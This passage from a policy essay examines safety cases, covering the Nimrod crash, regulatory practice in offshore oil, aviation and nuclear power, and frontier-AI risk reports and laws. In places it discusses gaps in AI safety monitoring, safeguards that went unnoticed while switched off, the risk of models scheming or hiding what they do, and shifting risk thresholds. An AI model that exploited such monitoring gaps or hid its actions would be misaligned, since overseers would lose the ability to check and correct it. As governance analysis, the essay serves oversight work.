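BAE responded to the review by saying that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. The source given for the fuel is only the most probable one, but that uncertainty doesn't excuse the safety case, because BAE had listed the hazard and nobody had dealt with it.

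Haddon-Cave's main explanation was a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Under the 3/n rule, even 30 years without any serious accident would only put an upper bound of about 1 in 10 per year on the fleet's serious accident rate. The most likely cause of the fire involved permanent refuelling equipment that dated only from about 1989, so roughly 15 of those years were relevant to it, and the bound for those years is about 1 in 5 per year.

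The review accuses BAE of deliberate concealment, but it describes the ministry's team as complacent and QinetiQ as lax. They expected the aircraft to be safe and treated the paperwork as a formality. A reader who looks only for deliberate concealment would therefore miss much of what went wrong.

### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Nancy Leveson (2014), an MIT professor who advised the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, thinks the problem extends far beyond one aircraft. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, she wrote that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect. She blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to interpret evidence as supporting it. Someone whose task is to argue that a system is safe will look for reasons to think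 so, and a reviewer who follows the argument can easily start doing the same.

Leveson preferred prescriptive regulation, in which the regulator sets the procedures a company must follow. She argued that following a required process avoids confirmation bias because the company does not choose which evidence to show. She also doubted that regulators could find enough experts to judge whatever argument a company submitted. Norway had about 100 people auditing 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500.

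Tracy White, an engineer who works with safety cases, replied that people from a prescriptive background tend to argue that a system is safe "because we did x,y,z", without explaining why those steps were enough. Andrew Rae, then at the University of York, saw no reason why a properly done safety case should be worse than prescription, but he was not convinced that any industry consistently did them properly. He compared safety cases to a car that is very safe below 40 miles an hour but that everyone drives at 50, and wrote that at some point he would have to stop calling it a safe car.

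Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), also at York, gave a longer answer in *Safety Cases*. They rejected some criticisms because they rested on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. They accepted that confirmation bias was a credible concern and described the evidence for the value of safety cases as poor. In much AI practice, however, engineers now do write safety cases only at the end of development, as Habli, Feakins and Morgan argued in their 2026 critique.

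For frontier AI, Leveson's criticism is stronger than her remedy, prescriptive rules. Such rules are based on experience with accidents and with measures that prevented them, and AI developers have little of that experience.

There is good reason to think that a persuasive safety case makes reviewers too confident, but no measurement of how large the effect is. In 2014, Rae proposed experiments to find out which errors reviewers miss, whether an explicit argument helps or hinders them in finding weaknesses, and how far someone can "prime" a reviewer to believe that a system is safe. Six years later, Habli and colleagues still found almost no research that tested such claims about safety cases.

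One possible remedy for whitewashing is to have someone argue the other side. *Assurance 2.0* recommends a "countercase", a full argument that the system is unsafe. Outside reviewers also help, but they usually get involved late and only occasionally.

### Fallacies in real safety arguments

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for bad reasoning in three real safety cases and reported the results in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. Two of them read each case independently, marked every step they thought faulty, and then agreed on a joint list.

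| Safety case | Fallacies on the joint list | Found by both reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 29 | 4 |
| Managing all of Europe's airspace as a whole | 14 | 4 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 2 | 0 |

The most common fault in the first safety case was evidence that did not bear on the claim. Its writers claimed, for instance, that the design of flight crew training was valid. They gave four reasons, but three established only that someone had specified parts of the training. An AI developer makes the same mistake if it describes how it designed its monitoring as evidence that the monitoring works.

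In the second, the writers argued that the whole airspace was safe because each region was safe, and ignored what happens when controllers in one region hand an aircraft to the next. The AI equivalent would be to test agents one at a time and then run hundreds of them together.

Both reviewers found the waste store's safety case the most convincing. It covered ten million years, so its writers could not rely on a record of safe operation and gave several separate arguments instead. One of the two remaining faults was that they claimed to have treated uncertainties pessimistically but gave no evidence of it. The safety case is encouraging for AI because it suggests that people can argue carefully about a harm that nobody can observe in advance.

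Less encouragingly, only 8 of the 45 fallacies were on both reviewers' lists. This figure greatly exaggerates their disagreement, because one reviewer marked only the first few instances of a fault that recurred about 15 times. If he had marked them all, the overlap would have been about 19. Even then, each of the other 26 would have been on only one list, so a single reader of an AI risk report will probably miss some of its weak steps.

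Greenwell and colleagues compiled a catalogue of 33 fallacies from their findings and five older lists. They left out deliberate deception because they assumed safety arguments do not contain it, and wishful thinking because nobody is likely to write it down. A reviewer can therefore use the catalogue to show that an argument is bad, but not that its writers had settled on the conclusion beforehand.

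### Seven tests

Regulators usually assume that an activity which demonstrates safety would have revealed any danger. Rae and Alexander (2017) describe the underlying problem, which is that this assumption can be false, and call it "probative blindness" in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*. The first test below checks for it directly, and the other six check for signs of it that an outsider can see.

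| Test | Warning sign | In the Nimrod safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Could the conclusion have come out otherwise? | Nobody can describe a result that would have changed it | Those involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" |
| Did the developer fix its thresholds beforehand? | The limit moves as the system approaches it | The ministry's team rated the fatal hazard "Tolerable" without a sound basis |
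| Does the developer report contrary evidence? | Every result points the same way | BAE did not disclose how many hazards remained open |
| Does it record dissent? | The authors seem unanimous on a hard question | Nobody asked the crews and engineers who knew the aircraft |
| Does the scope match the danger? | The hardest question falls just outside it | The safety case did not address the lack of fire suppression in the bay |
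| Does the developer correct errors publicly? | New facts never change an old conclusion | A duct burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, which should have been a "wake up call" |
| Does a decision follow from the result? | The same thing would have happened whatever the result | The ministry and QinetiQ signed off unfinished work |

An honest developer may fail one of these tests because, for example, it doesn't know enough about a new kind of risk to set a sensible threshold in advance. A developer can also pass some of them for show, since admitting a small mistake or printing a mild objection does it little harm. A result that hurts the company, such as a delayed release or a worse rating than it last published, is harder to fake. A reviewer should look for at least one such result in the company's history.

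### The filters that were off for eleven months

Anthropic's August 2026 report contains a correction of this kind. The company runs classifiers, programs that block a model from helping anyone make biological weapons. According to The Next Web, Anthropic first released models with these safeguards in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so no reviewer would have seen a dangerous conversation. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic acknowledged that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

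Anthropic then used a model, Claude Sonnet 5, to search everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tried to break the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 of the 378, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Even if none of those 30 were harmful, up to about 35 of the 378 could have been, at 95% confidence. Sonnet 5 may also have missed harmful conversations, and Anthropic could measure how often it does so by planting some.

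Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk, but it changed its February rating from "very low" to "low". The changed rating must be the one for known weapons, because the February rating for new ones was already "low". The company explained that it had not considered the contractor platforms in February and that the discovery made other unknown problems of this kind more likely.

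On the favourable reading, this is how an honest process should work, because Anthropic found a fault, told the public, and lowered its opinion of its earlier work. The Nimrod's reviewers did nothing comparable. As The Next Web notes, no rival has published anything similar about its safeguards. It is more likely that rivals have not looked for such gaps, or have not disclosed them, than that they have none.

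On the unfavourable reading, the February report failed the first test. Anthropic would have published "very low" whether or not the classifiers were running on those platforms, because nobody had checked. By then, the gap in classifier coverage had lasted about nine months. Only an outside tip revealed a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained a key to other models, including Mythos Preview, which ran without the biological classifiers for about two weeks.

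The correction is good evidence that Anthropic is willing to report bad news. But it is also evidence against the method behind the original rating, so a reviewer should ask what Anthropic has done since to find parts of its business that its risk reports leave out.

### Thresholds that change

Anthropic has a weaker record on fixed thresholds. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, has become less specific over time.

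| Date | What the policy relied on |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Tests specified in advance, and safety levels with lists of required controls |
| October 2024 | An affirmative case that a model is far enough below a danger threshold, with required safeguards above it |
| February 2026 | A "strong argument" that the risk is contained, as a recommendation for the whole industry |

Anthropic gave reasons for each change. In 2024 it wrote that preset tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. In 2026 it called lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". These reasons are respectable and resemble White's objection to prescription, since a company can complete every item on an old list without making a new kind of system safe.

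However, an outsider can check whether the company has complied with a list of controls, but not whether it has met a requirement for a "strong argument". According to the February policy, developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, so third parties should ideally decide which arguments are adequate. Until they do, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the company's own argument is good enough.

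The wording of the policy's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons has also changed since February. It then covered AI that could "significantly help" capable attackers make weapons far worse than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. By August, it covered AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic reported that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift, meaning extra ability, but do not meet the new threshold. So they may well have met the old one.

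Mowshowitz thinks a model substituting for experts is a reasonable main scenario, but he worries about ignoring other ways a model might help. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax a rule, because otherwise they would never dare to write a strict one, but he thinks the bar for doing so should be much higher just as a model approaches the limit. He now expects AI companies to reword a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed the threshold. If he is right, the written threshold adds little protection for the public beyond the company's own judgement.

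A company that rewords a threshold can make the change less suspicious by publishing the result under both wordings. Anthropic did part of this by disclosing the possible uplift in its own report, which is the only reason readers know about it. The report would be more convincing if Anthropic stated plainly whether the models crossed the February threshold, and what it would have had to do if they had.

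### Contrary evidence, dissent and scope

Anthropic does well at reporting contrary evidence. According to Mowshowitz, its internal monitoring has a second stage that cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185. The company disclosed that in two cases this stage also threw out most of the true alarms, and it described which kinds of activity the monitors do not cover. A company trying only to reassure readers would have left these details out.

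But it is less clear that contrary evidence changes Anthropic's conclusions. Mowshowitz complains that the company several times concedes a version of one of his objections and then carries on as if it had not. The safety engineer Tim Kelly, quoted by Haddon-Cave, describes a related fault, the "apologetic safety case", in which the writer admits that something does not quite work and then explains why this is acceptable. Some of these explanations are good. To judge which, a reader can ask whether the rating would have been different if the report had left out the admitted weakness.

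Anthropic's record on dissent is mixed. The disagreement among senior staff about raising the rating became public through Claude's review of the misalignment section, for which the reviewing model, Mythos 5, had access to internal messages and documents. The model also wrote that part of the section was "more reassuring than the full record supports", and it objected that an incident it considered among the most informative had been removed entirely. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, given more time, the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail. The company deserves credit for publishing these criticisms, but publishing before fixing the problems suggests that it put the deadline first.

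The report's scope leaves out some serious dangers. Mowshowitz finds it odd that cyberattacks are not among its main threats, although he understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own. Anthropic said it raised its misalignment rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents, so the exclusion is hard to justify.

### Whether anything follows from the result

A risk report matters most if a bad result would stop or delay something. Anthropic committed in its earlier policy to reducing the risk from its models to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. It dropped that unilateral commitment in the February 2026 version.

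The company justified the change by arguing that if one developer stopped to add safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. It conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The argument could be correct, but it weakens the link between a risk report and any decision. The policy commits Anthropic to delaying a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It must also delay if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and it has not yet matched their safeguards. Both conditions depend on what rivals are doing, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply. In an ordinary close race, the policy sets no level of risk at which the company must stop. It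 requires Anthropic to explain why the benefits justify the risk. If that argument relies heavily on what competitors are doing, the board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

A developer can fail this test without whitewashing. Anthropic could describe its risks honestly and still be taking risks it should not.

### When the best argument is weak

After reading the claims about misalignment, Mowshowitz was slightly less confident that the risk was low. He had assumed that Anthropic would present its best arguments, and he had expected better ones.

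This follows from a rule of probability known as the conservation of expected evidence. A reader's confidence before opening a report must equal the average of the confidence they might have afterwards, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

P(safe) = P(strong) × P(safe | strong) + P(weak) × P(safe | weak)

Here "strong" and "weak" describe the argument the reader finds, and P(safe | strong) is the reader's confidence that the model is safe after finding a strong one. Suppose a reader is 90% confident that a model is safe, sees a 70% chance of finding a strong argument, and would become 95% confident after finding one. A weak argument must then lower the reader's confidence from 90% to about 78%, because the two possible results, weighted by their probabilities, must average 90%. A reader who says that a strong argument would be reassuring but a weak one would change nothing is inconsistent,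 and treats the report as something that can only help the company.

How far a weak argument lowers a reader's confidence depends on how likely they thought a strong one was. If the same reader had expected a strong argument with only 10% probability, a weak one would lower their confidence only to 89%. The drop should also be smaller if the company may have held back its best evidence, or if it had little time to write the argument. METR found the published argument for several of Anthropic's claims poor, but still agreed with the claims because it had better evidence from elsewhere.

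Readers who mark down a developer for publishing a weak argument but ignore one that publishes nothing risk punishing the wrong company, and they make silence the safest choice for developers. They should usually count silence against a developer too, because a company with a strong argument has good reason to publish at least an outline of it.

### Whitewashing with numbers

Requiring a failure probability would not fix any of this. Leveson described a conversation with a European regulator who said he could not do his job without probabilistic risk assessment, because the systems in his industry had become too complex for regulators to understand. She asked how he could know whether the calculated probabilities were reasonable if he did not understand the designs, and he had no answer. The companies' figures could all have been right, but he would have approved them even if they were wrong,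 as managers once accepted a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 for the Space Shuttle.

Greenwell and colleagues' catalogue includes five mathematical fallacies, among them "faith in probability" and "pseudo-precision". Selective reporting is another way to mislead with accurate figures. Suppose an unsafe model has a one in five chance of passing any safety test. If a company runs ten independent tests, there is an 89% chance that the model passes at least one, and the company can publish that result with the correct sample size and confidence level. A reviewer would find no error in the arithmetic, so to discover the problem they would have to ask how many tests the company ran and whether it chose which one to report before it saw the results.

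## How regulators decide without a failure probability

British regulators once required numerical risk estimates from the offshore oil industry but later dropped the requirement. In July 1988, leaking fuel ignited on Piper Alpha, a platform in the North Sea. The disaster killed 165 workers and two rescuers (Pape 1992, *The Role of QRA in Offshore Safety Cases*). A public inquiry led by the judge Lord Cullen found that nobody had properly assessed the platform's hazards. The inquiry heard from several experts in quantified risk assessment (QRA), which estimates numerically how often accidents will happen and how much harm they will do.

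The regulations that followed in 1992 required operators to submit safety cases to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. Operators had to use quantitative risk assessment (QRA) for some of the measures that protected people on board. HSE's first guidance also set a maximum frequency for the loss of the "temporary refuge", where workers shelter in an emergency, and only QRA could show whether a platform met it.

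Ian Whewell, who used to run HSE's offshore division, describes the problems with quantified risk assessment in *Quantified Risk Assessment (QRA) the HSE offshore experience*. Operators hired consultants who had little to do with the daily running of the platforms, and the consultants' calculations did not fully reflect conditions on board. Two experts could start from the same data and reach different conclusions, so an operator could get the result it wanted. Once an operator had a figure showing that its overall risk was acceptable, it used the figure to argue against further safety improvements.

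HSE withdrew the limit for the refuge and then, in 2005, the legal requirement for QRA. Whewell still considers QRA very useful for comparing options, but he has serious doubts about it as an absolute measure of risk. His account does not show that the numbers made platforms more dangerous. HSE reported in 2006 that offshore incidents had fallen, and the head of its offshore division partly credited the 1992 regulations.

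HSE's *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, written for the 2005 regulations, let operators choose between qualitative, semi-quantitative and quantitative methods for each risk. Operators had to explain their choice. Under the same rule, an AI developer could still describe a risk as "very low", but it would have to explain why it had not given a number.

Two of HSE's other principles would be useful for AI. An operator must not divide a risk into so many parts that each looks trivial while the total is substantial. If an operator uses a calculation to justify leaving out a safeguard that good practice or engineering judgement would favour, it must explain that decision in detail.

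Newer regulations have replaced those of 2005, but an operator still cannot start production until the regulator has accepted its safety case. The operator must normally submit the case six months in advance. An independent verifier examines the equipment that safety depends on, and the operator must record any reservations the verifier expresses about the list of that equipment or the plan for checking it.

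### What "reasonably practicable" means in figures

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* divides risks into three regions. HSE normally rules out an activity in the top region whatever its benefits. In the middle region, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. In the bottom region, HSE does not usually ask for further reductions, although the operator must still take any reasonably practicable measure.

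| Person at risk | Normally unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year | 1 in a million a year |
| Member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |

HSE describes a one-in-a-million annual risk of death for an individual as "very low". But limits on individual risk do not work for catastrophes. If a disaster would kill 10 million of the world's 8 billion people at random, its probability could reach 8% a year before anyone's risk of dying in it exceeded 1 in 10,000 a year.

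HSE therefore has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. If the limit became stricter in proportion to the number of deaths, it would be 1 in 100,000 a year for 1,000 deaths and 1 in a billion for 10 million. The GovAI sketch's limit for 1,000 deaths is 1 in 10 million, which is a hundred times stricter than 1 in 100,000.

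An AI regulator could not simply adopt these figures. HSE based the limit for 50 deaths on the industrial sites at Canvey Island, on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. It warns that the limit may not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam. HSE also describes all its limits as guidelines, and says that the limits on risk to individuals "rarely bite" because most industries keep the risk well below them.

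Most decisions concern the middle region, where an operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE (2025) does not define "gross", and suggests that inspectors look at what others did in comparable circumstances. The 2006 offshore principles valued a life at £1 million, but the industry typically multiplied this by six to allow for uncertainty and for accidents with many deaths. HSE considered six the minimum for offshore work. An operator would therefore have to adopt a measure that cost £4 million and was expected to save one life.

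An official can apply the same test to an AI safeguard by working out how much it would have to reduce the chance of a catastrophe:

required reduction = cost ÷ (deaths × £6 million)

If a safeguard costs £60 million and the catastrophe would kill 10,000 people, the developer should adopt it if it lowers the probability by at least 1 in 1,000. If the catastrophe would kill a million, a reduction of 1 in 100,000 is enough. The developer still has to estimate the absolute reduction, because a relative figure isn't enough. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that cut the risk of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. A cut of that proportion is worth far more if the probability of scheming causing a catastrophe would otherwise be 1 in 100 than if it would be 1 in a million.

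HSE lets operators avoid much of this arithmetic by showing that they follow recognised good practice or do at least as well. Frontier AI has few agreed standards, but an official could start by comparing companies. If one developer runs its biological filters on every platform and another does not, the second should have to explain why.

### Aircraft, where severity sets the rigour

Aviation regulators set numerical limits on the probability of failure, and they also define their probability terms in words. *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives the numerical limits for the systems of large aircraft.

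| Worst effect of the failure | Term for the highest permitted probability | Average per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major: for example, physical distress to passengers | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous: for example, a few deaths or serious injuries | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 1 in a billion or less |

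Defined in words, an "extremely improbable" failure is one that nobody expects to happen to any aircraft of a given type during its working life. The FAA began assigning numbers to such terms in 1982, as aircraft systems became more complex. Its *AC 25.1309-1A*, an earlier version of the guidance, explains that officials had found some new designs difficult to judge.

Calculated probabilities supplement engineering judgement, and a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a failure is extremely improbable. The FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely the manufacturer thinks it is. Several failures count as one unless someone can show that they are independent. By that definition, a model that could hide what it was doing would be a single failure that could undermine much of Anthropic's August 2026 argument about misalignment.

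The FAA does not require a probability where it cannot get a reliable one. It considers it infeasible to calculate how often crews make mistakes, so the manufacturer must instead show that a warning will appear, that the crew will recognise it, and that the crew can reasonably be expected to take the necessary action in time. For escape slides and emergency lighting, the circumstances of an evacuation vary too much to calculate a probability, so the FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests. The FAA's probability calculations also leave out sabotage. This is a serious gap for anyone hoping to copy them for AI, because many of the worst AI risks involve a person or a model causing harm on purpose.

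The FAA treats software differently because no feasible amount of testing could confirm a failure rate of one in a billion. It asks for "development assurance", a planned set of activities for finding and correcting errors in requirements, design and code. The worse the possible consequences of a software error, the more rigorous these activities must be.

The usual standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, in which software that could contribute to a catastrophe is Level A and software with no effect on safety is Level E. Level A has 71 objectives, compared with 26 for Level D, and someone other than the item's developer has to check 30 of the 71. Level A testers must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if software applies the brakes only when the wheels are turning and the aircraft's weight is on them, the tests have to show that each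 condition separately affects whether the brakes are applied.

Compliance with DO-178C, a standard for aviation software, does not establish a failure rate. The committee that wrote the previous version (1992) looked for a way to set numerical requirements for software errors and concluded that the available methods were not trustworthy enough. *AMC 20-115D* (2017), issued by the European aviation regulator EASA, accepts DO-178C as one way to comply with the rules. A manufacturer may use another method if EASA agrees that it makes the software equally safe.

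Even aviation experts disagree about what the levels mean. In *Comment-Response Document 2016-07* (2017), the regulator EASA argued that for development errors, a target such as "extremely improbable" becomes a level of confidence in the development process. Airbus objected that assigning a level is not a safety objective. Boeing worried that readers would infer a link between the level and a failure probability. EASA kept its view but withdrew the proposed text as too controversial. An individual commenter pointed out that one development error can affect several identical backup systems at once. The same danger exists when a company uses copies of one AI model to check each other's work.

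An AI regulator could adopt DO-178C's principle that more severe harms call for more rigorous development, but it could not easily adopt the standard itself. Aircraft engineers write down what the software must do and trace each requirement to the code that carries it out. Developers of a language model train most of its behaviour, so they cannot trace it in this way.

The FAA's treatment of hidden failures would be easier to copy. Manufacturers must eliminate a serious hidden failure if practical, and otherwise limit how long it can last. One accepted way is to check often enough that the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks is at most 1 in 1,000. If a warning system fails once in 100,000 hours on average, someone would have to check it at least every 100 hours. Anthropic's biological filters were off on its contractor platforms for eleven months before the company noticed.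 A regulator could require a developer to send a harmless test request through every filter each day, and could do this without knowing the probability of a biological attack.

### The limited claim at Sizewell B

Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the east coast of England, began operating in 1995. It was the first British reactor to rely on software for its main protection system, which shuts the reactor down when instruments detect a fault. The original target was for the system to fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it was called on, but the final safety case only needed it to fail no more than once in 1,000.

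The nuclear regulator had reason to doubt the stricter figure. The program was large and complicated, and assessors could not infer a precise failure rate from the quality of the engineering. Supporting a limit of 1 in 10,000 by testing alone would have taken about 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure, compared with 3,000 for a limit of 1 in 1,000. The operator also had to show that the developers had followed good practice, and to have independent specialists analyse the code.

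A weaker claim was acceptable because the station had a second protection system that used no software. Suppose a plant needs the chance that both systems fail to be below 1 in 10 million for each emergency. If the regulator allows a claim of only 1 in 1,000 for the software, the backup must fail less than once in 10,000 emergencies, provided the two fail independently. Independence is easier to argue for when the backup is simpler and uses different technology, although both systems could still share a faulty sensor or a mistake by the plant's designers.

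An AI regulator could similarly limit how much credit a developer gets for one type of evidence. It might decide, for example, that good results on an alignment assessment can never reduce the estimated chance of misalignment by more than a factor of ten. A developer that needed a larger reduction would have to get it from something else, such as restrictions on what the model can reach. The factor of ten would be a judgement, but it would be the regulator's and would apply equally to every developer.

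### What the European Union asks for

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale attacks and loss of control. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Under its Safety and Security chapter, a provider estimates the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. The code's examples of estimates include scores such as "moderate" or "critical". Estimates may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, so a provider can comply without giving a failure probability.

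The chapter is stricter about acceptance. For each systemic risk, a company must normally define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also allow a safety margin for mistakes and changes after release. The company may proceed with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable.

The company sets the tiers itself, so the problem of moving thresholds remains. But it must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies its decision and describes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Anthropic's August report listed limitations but not the evidence that would change its conclusion. A report under the code should be clearer about this.

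The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Meta declined to sign the code and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, but the Act applies to companies whether or not they sign.

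### What California and New York ask for

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A large developer is one that has annual revenue above $500 million and trains models using more than a set amount of computing. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

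The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It sets no minimum probability for such a risk to count as material, and it does not require developers to calculate how likely an incident is.

A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

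Under this rule, vague statements are safer for a company than precise ones. It would be hard to prove that "very low" was false when nobody has defined it, but an investigator can check a claim that filters cover all of a company's platforms. A regulator that wants precise claims should therefore make them compulsory, because otherwise a lawyer might advise the company to leave them out.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on changes that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's.

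The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours, and avoid false or misleading statements. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York will also have an office to oversee developers, but neither state requires a developer to get approval for its safety case before releasing a model.

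### Testing safety claims in court

A court can examine a developer's safety claims after something goes wrong. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable. OpenAI had called the break-in a "warning shot", but that does not establish whether anyone should have foreseen it.

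If the case depends on what OpenAI could have foreseen, a failure probability may matter less than internal records. A court could ask whether earlier tests had shown similar behaviour, who knew about it, and which precautions the company considered and rejected. A developer could record this information in a hazard log. A good log would help the company show that it had acted reasonably, but many unresolved warnings in the log would help the state.

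Courts are a poor substitute for review in advance. In a lawsuit, a judge can order a company to hand over documents that a voluntary reviewer would never see. But lawsuits normally start after an incident, and a settlement could end one before anyone rules on the safety claims. The threat of a lawsuit may also discourage staff from writing down their doubts, which would deprive reviewers of some of the most useful evidence.

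### Proposals for a numerical limit

The GovAI sketch's limit of one in ten million a year is one of several suggested for AI. Ryan Greenblatt suggests a limit of 0.25% for existential catastrophe over a company's lifetime. Over 25 years of AI development, that would average about 1 in 10,000 a year, which is a thousand times the GovAI limit, and for a much worse event. Neither figure comes from a public decision about what risk is acceptable.

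British nuclear policy offers an example of how to set a limit on risk. After the public inquiry into Sizewell B, its chairman, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond. HSE quotes him as saying that public opinion "should underlie the evaluation of risk". That principle is a good reason to set a limit for AI, even if nobody can yet show that a model meets it, because each AI company currently decides for itself how much risk other people should bear.

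In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), GovAI researchers Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argued that developers should use a limit on risk to help set limits on capabilities, then base most decisions on capabilities, which are easier to measure than risk. They thought regulators should ultimately set the limit on risk, and that this limit could guide decisions more directly if risk estimates became more reliable.

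Suppose a regulator decides that AI may add no more than 1 in 100,000 a year to the chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. Experts might conclude that this rules out any model that more than doubles a novice's chance of completing certain laboratory steps. A company could then test its model for this in a controlled trial. The link between the limit and the trial would still be uncertain, but the regulator would have to explain it once for everyone, and could revise it if better evidence appeared.

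Britain's offshore experience is the best evidence against making developers prove that they meet a numerical limit. A company that needs a figure below one in ten million to release a system will probably find a consultant who can produce one. Modellers' estimates of AI risk already differ by a factor of ten or more, so the company could choose a favourable one. A limit may also discourage improvements once a company has met it, although HSE avoids this in principle by requiring operators to keep reducing risk below the limit where reasonably practicable.

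A fixed limit could also lead a regulator to refuse every advanced model, because none could demonstrate such a low risk. Supporters of the limit might accept that result if they think the true risk is several per cent. A regulator who wants some models to be released would do better to use the limit to set requirements that developers can test than to make developers prove that their models meet it.

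### Proposals for compulsory assessment and outside testing

In June, Anthropic (2026) published its own proposals for governments, the *Advanced AI Framework*. The proposals would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Each developer would publish a risk report at least every six months and regularly engage an independent evaluator, who would have access to the developer's most capable models and the unredacted report.

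The evaluator would publish a review of whether the report contained enough information, whether its reasoning was rigorous, whether its redactions were appropriate, and whether the evaluator disagreed with its key claims. These criteria are close to those METR used in 2025. The company generally could not restrict what the evaluator published, except to protect confidential information. This would remove the veto that Anthropic has had over some of METR's work. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

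Anthropic also proposed that readers with only public information should be able to follow most of the report's reasoning and reach a similar conclusion about the risk as someone with full access would. Anthropic's own reports do not always meet this standard, since METR thought less of the company's monitoring after seeing evidence withheld from the public.

The framework does not set a numerical limit either. In one of its several options for blocking unsafe models, an agency could act if a risk assessment or independent evaluation found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", with no figure for "significant". One suggested safeguard against government overreach would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. If the developer and its evaluator both wrote that the risk was low, an official who disagreed could act only after finding another violation, such as the evaluator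 not having had enough time or access.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside companies, and let the government block risky training. Amodei also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build its successor. His proposals would let officials intervene earlier than the June framework, whose powers were mainly over deployment.

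An official can enforce a waiting period without estimating the risk, but its value depends on what happens during the wait. METR spent more than two months reviewing the 2025 pilot report, which covered a much weaker model, so 60 days may be barely enough for one thorough review. If the reviewer found a serious gap, the developer would have little time to run new experiments.

### Accepting, imposing conditions, asking for evidence or refusing

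An official with the power to decide can accept a qualitative safety case, accept it with conditions, ask for specific evidence, or refuse it. A simplified calculation shows when each option might make sense.

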